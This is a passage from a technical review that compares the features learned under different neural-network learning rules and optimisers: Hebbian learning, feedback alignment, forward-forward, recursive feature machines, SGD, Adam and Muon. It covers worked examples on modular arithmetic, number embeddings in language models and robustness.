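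The simulations fit this account. Networks with strong Hebbian learning reached zero error especially fast, but their hidden layers no longer reflected the hierarchy of plants, animals, trees and birds. The output layer had learned the properties from a hidden code that did not reflect those properties. Networks with strong anti-Hebbian learning did worse, and in the same training time they separated only the broadest categories.

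Changing the feedback strength had a subtler effect. The networks learned the task perfectly at every strength, but strongly negative feedback made them emphasise broad distinctions, such as plants against animals, and strongly positive feedback made them emphasise fine ones, such as oak against pine. Judging by the equations, this happens because feedback adds γ(*yy*ᵀ − *ŷŷ*ᵀ)*W*₂ to the output layer's update. When γ is positive, this term makes the output weights grow, most of all for the broad distinctions that account for most of the variation in the properties. With larger output weights, a smaller difference in the hidden layer is enough to produce the right output. Suppose two distinctions have strengths (singular values) of 3 and 1 in the data. If training starts from tiny weights, the ratio of their squared sizes in the hidden layer ends at 3 to 1 under gradient descent, but at only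 about 1.4 to 1 when γ = 1.

These differences affect how the networks generalise. Cao and colleagues added an output unit for a new property and trained only the weights from the hidden layer to that unit, using the fact that the oak has the property. The gradient descent network extended the property to other objects according to the hierarchy, much as children do. A network with γ = 1 and a slight anti-Hebbian term had learned to represent siblings such as oak and pine as opposites, and its predictions did not follow the hierarchy, even at the end of training.

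So different rules can learn different features on the same task at the same training error, but it's unclear how often this happens in practice. The inputs were chosen so that an unsupervised rule could not find the categories, whereas photographs of oaks and pines do look alike. Cao and colleagues expect that Hebbian learning could recover a hierarchy when the inputs contain one. A linear network also can't form the nonlinear combinations of pixels needed to recognise a tree, and a network with one hidden layer can't show whether differences between rules grow or fade over many layers.

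### Very wide networks

*The Influence of Learning Rule on Representation Dynamics in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) develops a theory that covers nonlinear and deeper networks, in the limit where each layer has infinitely many units. How much the rules differ depends on how much the hidden layers change during training. In the "lazy" regime, all the rules have identical features because none of them changes the features from their random starting values.

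In the "rich" regime, hidden features do change. Bordelon and Pehlevan solved one case exactly, a linear network with one hidden layer and whitened inputs. Gradient descent and feedback alignment both strengthen the hidden layer's response along a single direction, the one that matches the labels, but by different amounts. Let *g* be the target's size times a setting that controls the richness of learning. The strength of the response starts at 1 and ends at √(1 + *g*²) under gradient descent. Under feedback alignment with independent random feedback, it ends at 1 + *c*², where *c*³/2 + *c* = *g*. Feedback alignment changes the features more than gradient descent when *g* is 1, ending at 1.59 against 1.41, but less when *g* is 10, ending at 7.1 against 10.0. A probe would find the same information in both networks, but the distances would differ, as with the pair (*a*, *b*) and (10*a*, *b*)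 from the discussion of similarity measures.

Networks trained with direct feedback alignment, a variant that sends the output error straight to every hidden layer through random weights, also learned task-related features. When feature learning was strong, the last of three hidden layers in a nonlinear network arranged its inputs almost entirely by label.

A Hebbian rule that used errors did not produce such features. Bordelon and Pehlevan multiplied each Hebbian change by the square of the current output error. Squaring removes the sign, so a tree and a lamp post with equally large errors in opposite directions push the hidden weights in the same way. The network still learned its task, but mostly in the output layer, and its hidden features followed the statistics of the inputs. For hidden layers to learn what backpropagation learns, the rule has to use errors to set the direction of each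 unit's change, not just its size.

The theory covers fully connected networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that feedback alignment does less well in convolutional networks on complex images, where the rules may also differ more in the features they learn.

### Forward-forward learning and the role of the objective

The forward-forward algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 2022, sends no error from one layer to another. In its supervised form, the network receives each picture with a label written into some of its pixels. Each layer changes its weights to increase its "goodness", the sum of its squared activities, when the label is correct and to reduce it when the label is wrong. The network rescales the activities between layers so that a layer can't just use the previous layer's goodness. Each layer follows the gradient of its own objective, and nothing ensures that these gradients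 add up to the gradient of the network's overall error.

Forward-Forward learning seems to produce distinctive features. *Forward-Forward Learning achieves Highly Selective Latent Representations for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) reports that earlier work consistently found few units active at a time, highly specialised units and sharply separated clusters for different classes.

Brenig and Timofte (2023), in *A Study of Forward-Forward Algorithm for Self-Supervised Learning*, tested what information these features retain. They trained networks with four layers of 2,000 units to tell how far a picture had been rotated, then froze the networks and trained a linear classifier on their features to identify what was in the picture. On MNIST, forward-forward and backpropagation detected rotation almost equally well, with accuracies of 98.6% and 99.6%. But the linear classifier identified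 only 76.3% of digits from the forward-forward features, compared with 96.8% from the backpropagation features.

Brenig and Timofte also trained networks by backpropagation with the goodness objective applied to every layer, so the effect of the learning rule can be separated from that of the objective. Without this comparison, the previous result would look like strong evidence that the learning rule determines the features. The table gives the linear classifier's accuracy, in per cent, after training on rotation.

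| Training | MNIST (digits) | Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 (small photographs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, usual objective | 96.8 | 88.6 | 78.8 | 50.2 |
| Backpropagation, goodness at every layer | 68.7 | 78.7 | 67.1 | 48.2 |
| Forward-forward | 76.3 | 79.0 | 49.2 | 43.9 |

Changing the objective alone produced the whole loss on the digits and the clothing, about 40% of it on the house numbers, and about a third on the small photographs. The rest could be an effect of the rule, but the forward-forward networks were also worse at detecting rotation on those last two datasets. On the house numbers they scored 68.2%, against 76.9% for backpropagation with the same kind of objective. The objective therefore explains the difference on the digits, the clearest case at nearly equal accuracy.

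### Hebbian learning at similar accuracy

*Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) compares a Hebbian rule with backpropagation and with a form of target propagation, a local method that gives each layer a target activity. The Hebbian rule is a version of Oja's rule for many units, with all weights kept at zero or above. It trains the hidden layers without labels. All the networks had layers of the same width and received the same features, which pretrained models had extracted from video clips. In the main comparisons, about 10% of the connections remained after pruning.

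Inoue and colleagues then froze each network and trained a noisy bottleneck and a classifier on its last hidden layer. They measured the ratio of the information the bottleneck kept about the hidden layer to the information it kept about the correct label. When this ratio, which they call the task-information cost, is high, the bottleneck keeps a lot of detail that doesn't help with the task.

Networks with nearly the same accuracy could differ greatly in cost. With one hidden layer and a data set of 100 kinds of clip, backpropagation scored 62.8% with a cost of 25, and target propagation scored 62.7% with a cost of 100. On AVE, a smaller data set, backpropagation was more accurate than the Hebbian network (65.7% against 58.7%) but had a much higher cost (214 against 21).

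The gap on AVE disappeared when Inoue and colleagues kept backpropagation's weights at zero or above as well. Backpropagation then had an accuracy of 58.9% and a cost of 22, practically the same as the Hebbian network. Unlike ordinary backpropagation, this version also used the Hebbian network's activation function, input scaling and batch size. Together, the weight restriction and these settings can therefore explain a difference that seemed to come from the learning rule. A low cost doesn't require the restriction, since a classical version of Oja's rule without it had a cost of 20 on the 100-class data.

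The same check failed in networks with five hidden layers, because backpropagation with non-negative weights scored no better than chance. A stabilised version with extra connections that skip layers learned the 100-class task. In its single valid run, it had the same cost as the Hebbian network, 21, but its accuracy was 44.5%, compared with the Hebbian network's 56.9%. Even the closest comparison, between the Hebbian rule and backpropagation with non-negative weights, changes the objective as well as the rule, because only backpropagation uses labels to train the hidden layers.

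When the networks learned from the raw pixels of MNIST instead of pretrained features, the ordering changed. Backpropagation was more accurate than the Hebbian rule (96.5% against 91.7%) and had a lower cost (9.3 against 12.1). With non-negative weights, backpropagation was about as accurate as the Hebbian rule (92.0%) but had a higher cost (17.0).

A related Hebbian study, *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (2026), gives a reason why the features might differ on digits. It reports accuracy about 3.7% below that of a backpropagation network with the same hidden layer. It attributes the gap to the borders of the digits, which distinguish digits better than the central pixels that many of them share. An error signal can strengthen the connections from the borders, but a rule based on correlations cannot. This is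 a realistic version of the earlier example in which a Hebbian unit learned brightness and supervised gradient descent learned tree trunks.

None of these measurements shows directly whether two networks represent the same things. Two hidden layers could have the same task-information cost but retain different details. Inoue and colleagues leave comparisons of representational similarity and single-unit selectivity to future work.

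## Can a learner without gradient descent find the same solution?

The networks compared in the last section learn by making many small changes to their weights. The recursive feature machine (RFM) learns differently, but on some tasks it finds much the same features as a network trained by gradient descent.

### How a recursive feature machine works

Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines*, built the RFM from a kernel machine, an older kind of learner that keeps its training examples and judges each new input by its similarity to them. Its prediction for an input *x* is

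*f*(*x*) = Σ αᵢ*K*(*x*, *x*ᵢ),

where *K* measures the similarity between *x* and training example *x*ᵢ, and αᵢ sets how much that example counts. Solving one set of linear equations gives the values of α that fit the labels. In an ordinary kernel machine the similarity measure is fixed, so the machine learns no features.

The RFM makes the similarity measure adjustable. It measures the squared distance between inputs *x* and *z* as (*x* − *z*)ᵀ*M*(*x* − *z*), where *M* is a table of weightings. At first *M* treats all inputs alike. The algorithm then repeats three steps:

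1. Fit the kernel machine by solving the equations for α.
2. At each training example, calculate how steeply the prediction changes with each input. Multiply these slopes together in pairs and average the products over the examples. The result is the average gradient outer product, *G* = (1/*n*) Σ ∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)∇*f*(*x*ᵢ)ᵀ.
3. Replace *M* with *G*, or with a power of *G*, and start again.

In the earlier example, one input is a photograph's brightness and the other detects tree trunks. If the first fit gives a prediction that rises by 0.2 per unit of brightness and 0.8 per unit of trunk for every photograph, then *G* is [[0.04, 0.16], [0.16, 0.64]]. Two photographs that differ by 1 in brightness alone were at distance 1 before the update and are at distance 0.2 after it. If they differ by 1 in trunk alone, the distance falls from 1 to 0.8. The next fit will therefore treat photographs that differ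 only in brightness as nearly the same, and give more weight to trunks.

The "gradient" in the name is the derivative of the RFM's prediction with respect to the inputs, which shows which inputs matter. Gradient descent uses the derivative of the error with respect to the weights, and adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the error. The RFM takes no such steps, because it gets α from an exact solution and *M* from a formula.

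### The neural feature ansatz

The design came from an observation about neural networks. If *W* is the table of weights into a layer, then *W*ᵀ*W* records how strongly the layer amplifies each direction in its input. The neural feature ansatz (an ansatz is an educated guess at the form of an answer) states that in a trained network

*W*ᵀ*W* ∝ *G*ˢ

for some positive power *s*, with *G* computed from the network's own predictions. In other words, the layer amplifies whatever affects the output most.

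Radhakrishnan and colleagues tested this on 121 tabular classification tasks, using networks with five hidden layers. The median correlation between the two sides was above 0.85. In networks that detected smiles, neckties and other attributes in photographs of celebrities, it was above 0.97 for the first layer. They also compared the two learners on 12 such tasks and found that the direction the network's first layer amplified most had a correlation above 0.99 with the RFM's leading direction.

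Two learners can share a feature that is not an abstraction. In one experiment, Radhakrishnan and colleagues added a small star to the corner of photographs of planes and trucks, white for one class and black for the other. Both learners came to rely on the star. As they did, the RFM's accuracy on new images rose from 55.8% to 100%, and the network's rose from about 80% to 99.4%. Like the photographer's watermark described earlier, the star is useful for the task but doesn't summarise anything about planes or trucks.

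*On the Neural Feature Ansatz for Deep Neural Networks* (Tansley, Massart and Cartis, 2025) proves the ansatz for linear networks with *L* layers and balanced starting weights, where *s* is 1/*L*, but also gives a very small nonlinear network that violates it. The network takes two inputs, replaces negative values with zero, and adds the results. Apart from rescaling, its first layer can only pass the inputs through unchanged, so *W*ᵀ*W* is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. But both inputs are positive a quarter of the time, so *G* is ¼[[2, 1], [1, 2]], and no positive power of *G* is proportional to *W*ᵀ*W*. The failure is mild, since the square root of *G* has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with *W*ᵀ*W*.

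Boix-Adsera, Mallinar and colleagues found a much worse case in *The Features at Convergence Theorem* (2025). A network with four inputs has to learn 0.02*x*₁*x*₂ + *x*₃*x*₄. All but about one example in 100,000 are (1, 1, 0, 0), where only *x*₁ and *x*₂ affect the output. *G* is an average over examples, so these two inputs dominate it. But the weights have to be larger for *x*₃ and *x*₄, because the coefficient of their product is fifty times as large. The cosine similarity between the two sides of the ansatz fell below 0.07.

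Boix-Adsera and colleagues derived a relation that doesn't fail in this way. When training with weight decay reaches a point where the slope of the total loss is zero, the pull of the decay on each weight exactly balances the pull of the error. Rearranging that balance gives

*W*ᵀ*W* = −(1/*n*λ) Σ *g*ᵢ*h*ᵢᵀ,

where *h*ᵢ is the layer's input for example *i*, *g*ᵢ is the slope of the loss with respect to that input, and λ is the strength of the decay. In the bad case above, the two sides had a similarity of 0.994. For a common class of kernels, they showed that this relation and the ansatz lead to updates of the same form, which differ only in how much each pair of training examples counts. That explains why the ansatz usually works.

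The derivation uses only the point where learning ends, so any learning rule that stops where this loss has zero slope must satisfy the relation. Rules that stop elsewhere, such as a purely Hebbian one, need not satisfy it. A loss can also have many points with zero slope, so two rules that satisfy the relation may still learn different features.

In *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines*, Cheng, Kiani and colleagues (2026) worked out exactly how an RFM with a linear predictor changes from one fit to the next, given whitened inputs and unlimited data. Suppose the output depends on one direction with strength 1 and on another with strength 0.05, and the fit includes a penalty of 0.1 on large weights. If we ignore a small smoothing term, the first three fits give the strong direction strengths of 0.909, 0.901 and 0.900, and the weak one 0.045,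 0.016 and 0.007. The weak direction's strength keeps shrinking to zero in later fits. Reweighting therefore favours solutions that use few directions. Cheng and colleagues note that earlier analyses found the same preference in linear neural networks.

### Clock arithmetic with 61 hours

In modular arithmetic, numbers wrap round as they do on a clock. With a modulus of 61, 40 + 30 is 9, because 70 is 61 plus 9. In *Emergence in non-neural models*, Mallinar, Beaglehole and colleagues (2024) trained RFMs and neural networks on addition, subtraction, multiplication and division with this modulus.

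Each input has two groups of 61 units, with one unit switched on in each group to show which numbers to combine. As in the oak and pine experiment by Cao and colleagues, this code makes every pair of numbers equally different. An RFM that has not yet reweighted its inputs can compare two inputs only by counting the numbers they share. It treats 5 + 8 and 5 + 30 as similar because both contain a 5, but it cannot detect that 5 + 8 and 6 + 7 have the same answer.

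The RFM fitted its training pairs perfectly at every iteration. For about the first eight iterations, its accuracy on the remaining pairs stayed near zero, and the error on them hardly changed. Then accuracy rose sharply to 100%. Researchers call such a late jump grokking, and some had attributed it to properties of neural networks or gradient descent. Those explanations can't be complete if a kernel machine does the same thing.

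The features improved even during the iterations in which accuracy did not change. In the learned table *M*, the block that connects the first number to the second gradually became circulant, meaning each row is the row above shifted one place, wrapping round at the end. The entry for numbers *a* and *b* then depends only on *a* − *b*, or in a mirrored version only on *a* + *b*. Mallinar and colleagues measured how far the block was from this pattern, and the distance fell almost steadily over those iterations.

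The feature table for multiplication has the same stripes, but they appear only when the rows and columns are ordered by powers of 2. This ordering turns multiplication into addition, because multiplying two powers of 2 adds their exponents. With a modulus of 5, for instance, the first four powers of 2 are 2, 4, 3 and 1. Multiplying the first power, 2, by the second, 4, gives 8, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 5, and 3 is the third power.

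Mallinar and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer by gradient descent on half of the pairs. These networks grokked too, and *W*ᵀ*W* for their first layer had the same circulant blocks. Its correlation with the square root of *G* was between 0.92 and 0.96, depending on the operation.

### Why waves can add

Circulant tables suit this task because they only rescale and shift a wave that repeats a whole number of times around the clock. A learner with circulant features therefore handles numbers as combinations of waves.

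Waves can be used to do addition, such as 3 + 4 on a five-hour clock. Each hour is 72°, so 3 is at 216° and 4 is at 288°. The angles add to 504°, or 144° after removing a full turn, which is the position of 2. A learner can score each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between its position and 144°. It can do the same with a wave that goes round twice as fast, at 144° per hour, and add the two scores.

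| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow wave | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1 | 0.31 | −0.81 |
| Fast wave | 0.31 | −0.81 | 1 | −0.81 | 0.31 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

All the waves add up at the right answer and cancel equally at every other answer. The method works for every pair of numbers, including pairs that were not in the training data.

Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, showed how a network can add angles without any special machinery. Give each hidden unit a wave over the first number and a wave over the second, and let it square their sum. Since

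(cos *A* + cos *B*)² = 1 + ½cos 2*A* + ½cos 2*B* + cos(*A* + *B*) + cos(*A* − *B*),

the result contains cos(*A* + *B*), which is the wave for the sum. If the starting points of the waves are chosen suitably, the other terms cancel when the output layer adds up many units. Gromov wrote down weights that do this and found that networks trained with a modulus of 97 came close to them. Plain gradient descent and AdamW, a popular optimiser that adapts the step size for each weight, both led there.

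The evidence for the kernel machine is less complete. Mallinar and colleagues proved that a kernel machine with suitable circulant tables carries out exactly this Fourier method, but their proof uses every possible pair as training data and a separate table for each possible answer. They conjecture that the RFM in the experiments, which had one table and trained on only some of the pairs, works the same way.

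### The same solution or the same family?

The two learners share a loose pattern. Mallinar and colleagues generated random circulant tables and gave them to an ordinary kernel machine, which learned addition and multiplication better than an RFM that had to discover its own table. Random circulant features also helped networks. When trained on 17.5% of the pairs, networks given these features reached full accuracy within several hundred passes through the data, while networks without them had not reached it after 3,000. So many different tables solve the task, provided they have the right symmetry.

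Boix-Adsera and colleagues showed that changing the rule can change which member of this family is learned. They built a version of the RFM that uses their own relation in place of *G*, and trained it and the original on the same pairs with a modulus of 61. Both reached 100% accuracy and learned circulant blocks, but the blocks differed. On a collection of tabular data sets, the two versions were almost equally accurate, at about 85%, compared with 83.7% for a kernel machine that learns no features.

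Mallinar and colleagues also described a solution that neither the RFM nor the networks found. It places each of the two numbers on a single circle, which takes two coordinates per number and so four directions in total, far fewer than the learned features use. The preference for few directions that Cheng and colleagues analysed in linear machines therefore doesn't predict what happens here. The learners may use more waves because this separates the right answer from its neighbours more clearly. With 61 hours and only the slowest wave, the right answer scores 1 and its neighbours 0.995, while a full set of waves separates them completely. The unused solution still represents numbers with waves, so it relies on the same principle as the learned solutions but uses fewer waves.

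The agreement is also somewhat weaker evidence of convergence because Radhakrishnan and colleagues didn't choose the RFM's learning rule independently. They built it around a quantity they had observed in trained networks. Both learners also received the same labels and the same encoding of numbers, and both used a squared-error objective. The experiment shows that gradient descent on weights isn't necessary for learning these features, but it provides little evidence about how many other rules would find them.

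### Numbers in language models

Waves also appear in models that learned about numbers from ordinary text. A language model divides text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, studied the embeddings of the tokens for 0 to 999. They measured how strongly the embeddings vary with each period along the number line, and found peaks at periods of 2, 5 and 10 in every system they examined. These included transformers (the standard architecture for language models), several kinds of recurrent network, and older word embeddings that record only which words occur near each other.

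The same peaks appear in a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text. Writers presumably use round numbers more than others, so the counts rise and fall with a period of 10. A peak might therefore mean only that a model has learned how common each number is.

Fu and colleagues tested for something more useful by training linear probes to read a number's remainder, such as its last digit, from its embedding. They report the result as κ, which is 0 for guessing and 100 for a perfect score. With ten possible digits, a κ of 85 means the probe is right about 87% of the time. The models in the table had roughly 230 to 320 million parameters and all learned from the same 10 billion tokens.

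| System | κ for the last digit, trained with Muon | κ for the last digit, trained with AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 85 | 72 |
| Gated DeltaNet (recurrent) | 78 | 70 |
| Mamba-2 (recurrent) | 77 | 80 |
| LSTM (an older recurrent design) | not tested | near 0 |
| LSTM with residual connections | not tested | 39 |

Two simple word embeddings made from the same text scored in between. Word2vec, which learns to predict neighbouring words, got 29, and embeddings calculated from counts of neighbouring words got 27.

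AdamW and Muon use the same gradients but turn them into steps differently. Muon adjusts each weight matrix's update as a whole, so that a few directions don't dominate. Switching between the two changed the transformer's score by 13 points, but neither was better for every architecture. The architecture mattered more than the optimizer. Under AdamW, the transformer scored 72 and the LSTM scored 0, and giving the LSTM residual connections, which let signals bypass a layer, closed much of that gap.

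### Why a peak is not enough

The LSTM had a stronger peak at period 10 than the transformer, and a probe could still read nothing. Fu and colleagues proved that this can happen with an embedding that consists of a single number:

*e*(*n*) = *A* × (remainder of *n* after division by *T*) + *B* × (number of whole *T*s in *n*).

With *T* = 2 and *A* = 1, the remainder distinguishes odd numbers from even ones. If *B* is 0.001, the even numbers from 0 to 999 have embeddings between 0 and 0.5 and the odd ones between 1 and 1.5, so a single cut separates them. If *B* is 3, the numbers 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 have embeddings of 0, 1, 3, 4, 6 and 7. Odd and even numbers then alternate along the line, and the best single cut classifies only 50.1% of the thousand numbers correctly. Yet the average embedding of the odd numbers is exactly 1 above that of the even numbers in both cases, so the peak at period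 2 has the same height.

A peak measures how far apart the group averages are. A linear probe works well only if the numbers within each group are also close together, at least in the direction that separates the groups. In the LSTM, the numbers within each group were too spread out. Relative to the spread within groups, its best direction separated the last digits about a hundredth as well as the transformer's.

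The other half of the theorem, that no linear probe can beat chance without a peak, is slightly too strong. If 0, 2 and 4 have embeddings of 0, 0 and 3 while 1, 3 and 5 all have 1, the even and odd numbers have the same average embedding and there is no peak, but a cut at 0.5 classifies five of the six numbers correctly. The main lesson still holds that two systems can look alike in one measure of periodic structure and differ completely in the information a probe can read.

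Fu and colleagues also altered the training text to see where the readable structure comes from. When they replaced every number with a random one, keeping each number as common as before, the peaks remained but the transformer's score fell to chance. When they replaced the numbers in each passage with a run of numbers from other documents, the score fell from 85 to 29. When each number could interact with the words around it but not with other numbers, the score was 45. The last digit is therefore readable because of both the words and the other numbers that appear around each number.

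### Symmetry in word statistics

*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski et al., 2026) offers a theory of how such co-occurrence can produce waves. Language models arrange the months in a circle. Karkada and colleagues found that how often two months appear near each other in text depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A table of these frequencies, suitably normalised, is therefore circulant, like the blocks in modular arithmetic.

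Simple word embeddings learn the leading eigenvectors of this table. Its entries are close to the logarithm of how much more often two words occur together than chance would predict, the same quantity as in the idealised proof by Huh and colleagues. Suppose the table covers the four seasons, and the entry is 1 for a season with itself, 0 for neighbouring seasons and −1 for opposite ones. Two eigenvectors, (1, 0, −1, 0) and (0, 1, 0, −1), account for the whole table. Taking one coordinate from each puts spring at (1, 0), summer at (0, 1), autumn at (−1, 0) and winter at (0, −1), four points on a circle.

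The same reasoning predicts an open, gently rippled curve for historical years, which don't wrap round, and patterns that vary slowly across the map for American states. Karkada and colleagues found these shapes in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, in larger text-embedding models and inside large language models. These systems differ in architecture and objective, which suggests that the statistics of the text produce the shapes in all of them. But the large models all learned by backpropagation, so comparing them doesn't test whether the learning rule matters.

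Karkada and colleagues also deleted every record of two months occurring together, and the months still formed a circle in the right order in embeddings with 1,000 dimensions. Other words supply the missing information, because the time of year affects a large part of the vocabulary. For example, "ski" occurs with December more than with August, and the reverse is true of "beach". The time of year is therefore close to the kind of hidden variable that the natural abstraction hypothesis needs, one that leaves traces in so many places that a learner can recover it from any reasonable sample of them.

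Such pairwise statistics seem to account for only part of what transformers learn. Slow waves dominate in the theory, but the last digit follows a fast cycle that repeats a hundred times between 0 and 999. The embeddings that Fu and colleagues built from pairwise statistics scored 27 to 29 on the last digit. The transformer scored well above that, even when its numbers could not interact with one another.

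### When does a task force one solution?

Fu and colleagues came closest to an answer by training transformers only on addition, with two optimisers and two random seeds each. In one task the numbers had up to nine digits, and the model read them in groups of three. In the other, each number and each sum fitted in a single token.

With nine digits, every run learned the same periods, and probes for remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 were almost perfect. With three digits, the features depended on the optimiser and the seed, and the probes stayed near chance. Muon produced peaks at periods unrelated to 2, 5 or 10. AdamW learned to add unseen pairs with one seed and failed with the other.

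The difference comes from which solutions the task rules out. To add 1,700 and 2,600, the first model has to output 4 and then 300, and 300 is 700 + 600 wrapped round at 1,000. Only a circle of 1,000 steps works for every group of digits. Sums below 1,000 never wrap, so a circle of 1,000 steps, a circle of 1,111 steps and a straight line all fit the data equally well. Which one a model learns depends on the optimiser and on chance.

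In a further test, Fu and colleagues gave the same six-digit sums to two models, one that read numbers in groups of three digits and one that read most of them whole. Only the first learned the periodic features. The way data are presented to the learner can therefore determine whether different runs agree, even when the problem is the same.

Wrapping isn't always sufficient. When Fu and colleagues wrote the numbers in base 15, the model learned remainders modulo 3, 5 and 15, as expected. In base 16, where addition wraps round just as regularly, it learned no readable remainders, and its peaks fell at arbitrary periods. They suggest this is because remainders modulo 10 or 15 can be split into remainders modulo two smaller numbers with no common factor (2 and 5, or 3 and 5), whereas remainders modulo 16 can't. That would make the periodic solution easier to find in some bases than in others,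 though it exists in all of them.

Modular addition on a 61-hour clock does not strictly determine its solution either. Infinitely many functions give the right answer for every pair of whole numbers and differ on other inputs. Mallinar and colleagues know of no simple principle, comparable to a preference for smooth functions, that would lead a learner from half of the pairs to the rest. But the task does have a symmetry, because raising one number by 1 and lowering the other by 1 never changes the sum. A learner that generalises by using this symmetry in its feature table ends up with circulant blocks, and therefore with waves. The symmetry does not determine which waves the learner uses or how strongly it uses them, and the RFM's two versions already differ in this respect.

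## Do different optimisers and search methods produce different features?

Switching between AdamW and Muon, which affected the number features in the last section, is a small change of learning rule because it changes only how the backpropagated gradient is used. At the other extreme, people bred networks on a website by choosing pictures they liked, without using a gradient.

### From a gradient to a weight change

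Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) computes the gradient *G* on a small batch of examples and subtracts η*G* from the weights, where η is the step size. Adam, long the default for large networks, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient. It divides the first average by the square root of the second, so a weight whose gradient is always small moves about as far as one whose gradient is always large.

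Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. A matrix is a sum of patterns, each linking one input direction to one output direction with a strength called a singular value. Muon takes a running average of the gradient, *M*, and sets all its non-zero singular values to 1. If *M* = *U*Σ*V*ᵀ, where Σ holds the singular values, Muon subtracts *UV*ᵀ times the learning rate η from the weights.

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs, and its first gradient is [[2, 1], [1, 2]]. The gradient's singular values are 3 along (1, 1) and 1 along (1, −1).

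| Optimiser | First change, divided by −η | Strength along (1, 1) | Strength along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | [[2, 1], [1, 2]] | 3 | 1 |
| Adam | [[1, 1], [1, 1]] | 2 | 0 |
| Muon | [[1, 0], [0, 1]] | 1 | 1 |

Adam makes the four numbers equal, which in this case removes the weaker pattern entirely. Muon makes the two patterns equal.

### Strong features first, or all at once

*To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compares learning under gradient descent and Muon in a linear network with one hidden layer, whitened inputs and tiny starting weights. Suppose the data link inputs to outputs through several patterns, one of which has strength *s*, and let σ be the strength of that pattern in the network. Under gradient descent with very small steps, σ grows at a rate of 2σ(*s* − σ), so stronger patterns are learned faster, in a time proportional to 1/*s*.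 Under a simplified Muon with no running average, σ equals *t*² at time *t* until it reaches *s*, so the learning time is proportional to √*s*.

For example, take patterns with strengths of 4 and 1, and let both start at 0.001 under gradient descent. At time 1.5, the network has learned 98% of the strong pattern and 2% of the weak one. Under simplified Muon, both have reached a strength of 1 at time 1, which completes the weak pattern but only a quarter of the strong one. (The two time scales aren't comparable, but the order of learning is.)

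Gradient descent therefore passes through simple solutions, which use only the dominant patterns, before it reaches more complicated ones. This is a form of simplicity bias. The autoencoder described earlier did this when it learned one principal component after another. Muon lacks this bias because it makes weak patterns grow as fast as strong ones.

In the linear example, both optimisers end with the same input-output mapping. They would end with different mappings only if training stopped early or the data allowed more than one solution.

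### Two clues to the same answer

Dragutinović and colleagues trained small convolutional networks on pictures of handwritten digits, each with one added bright pixel whose position indicated the digit. A network could get every answer right by using the digit's shape, the pixel, or both. They then tested the networks on mismatched pictures, such as a 3 with the pixel for a 2.

The SGD network followed the digit more often than the pixel, and the Muon network did the opposite. Training ten times longer did not change which feature the SGD network followed more often. But a linear probe could read both features perfectly from the last hidden layer of both networks, so the networks differed in how much each feature influenced the answer.

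Dragutinović and colleagues also tested the networks on digits without the pixel, using each network's best score during training. SGD did better when the pixel had been faint in training, and Muon did better when it had been bright. SGD learns stronger patterns first, so it learns a faint pixel late but learns the pixel first once it is bright enough to dominate.

The linear theory fits the order of learning but doesn't explain why the pixel ended up dominant under Muon, since it predicts the same final strengths for both optimisers. The Muon network also had weight decay of 0.1, and the description of the SGD network doesn't include any, so the optimiser may not have been the only difference.

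### Shared structure

Another of their experiments comes closer to testing for an abstraction. A linear network received the numbers 1 to 4 from seven sources, each with its own code for them, and had to produce the same four answers through seven outputs. All signals passed through one hidden layer. Training covered only 14 of the 49 combinations of source and output.

Both SGD and simplified Muon learned those 14 perfectly, but only the SGD network answered the other 35 correctly. Its hidden layer used about four directions, enough to represent the number independently of its source. The Muon network used many more and had in effect memorised the combinations. A pathway that all the sources share receives gradients from all of them, so under SGD it grows faster than separate pathways. Muon removes that advantage by making the strengths equal.

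Dragutinović and colleagues found a similar difference in a small transformer that learned to count round a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The network trained with SGD could then count in steps of −2 almost as well as in steps of 2, but networks trained with Muon or Adam couldn't. This advantage disappeared when the team switched to cross-entropy loss, the usual objective for language models, and also when they added layer normalisation or the fully connected layers that ordinary transformers have. The experiment shows that an optimiser can determine whether a network learns a shared rule, but not that it does so in large language models.

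### Robustness and transfer

In *Muon Learns More Robust and Transferable Features than Adam*, Ruan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the optimisers in larger networks. They trained a convolutional network (ResNet-18) and a vision transformer (ViT-S) on ImageNet, and two language models, with 124 and 354 million parameters, on web text. For each architecture, they kept the data and amount of training fixed and tuned the step size separately for each optimiser. They left SGD out of the language comparison because it trains such models poorly.

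To test robustness, they added noise, blur and other damage to the images and typos to the text. Muon had the best average in all four networks, although SGD was slightly ahead on blur and digital distortions in ResNet-18. To test transfer, they froze the vision networks and trained linear classifiers to recognise satellite scenes, foods, flowers and car models from their features. Muon matched or beat the other optimisers in all eight comparisons. SGD did better than Adam in the convolutional network but worse in the transformer.

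Ruan and colleagues also found that the features differed in effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions that carry a representation's activity. It is 2 when two directions share the activity equally and about 1.4 when one carries 90% and the other 10%. The average over the vision transformer's layers was 6.9 for Muon, 3.4 for SGD and 1.9 for Adam. The paper's measure doesn't subtract each unit's average activity, so activity common to all pictures could lower the score without affecting the distances between the pictures' representations.

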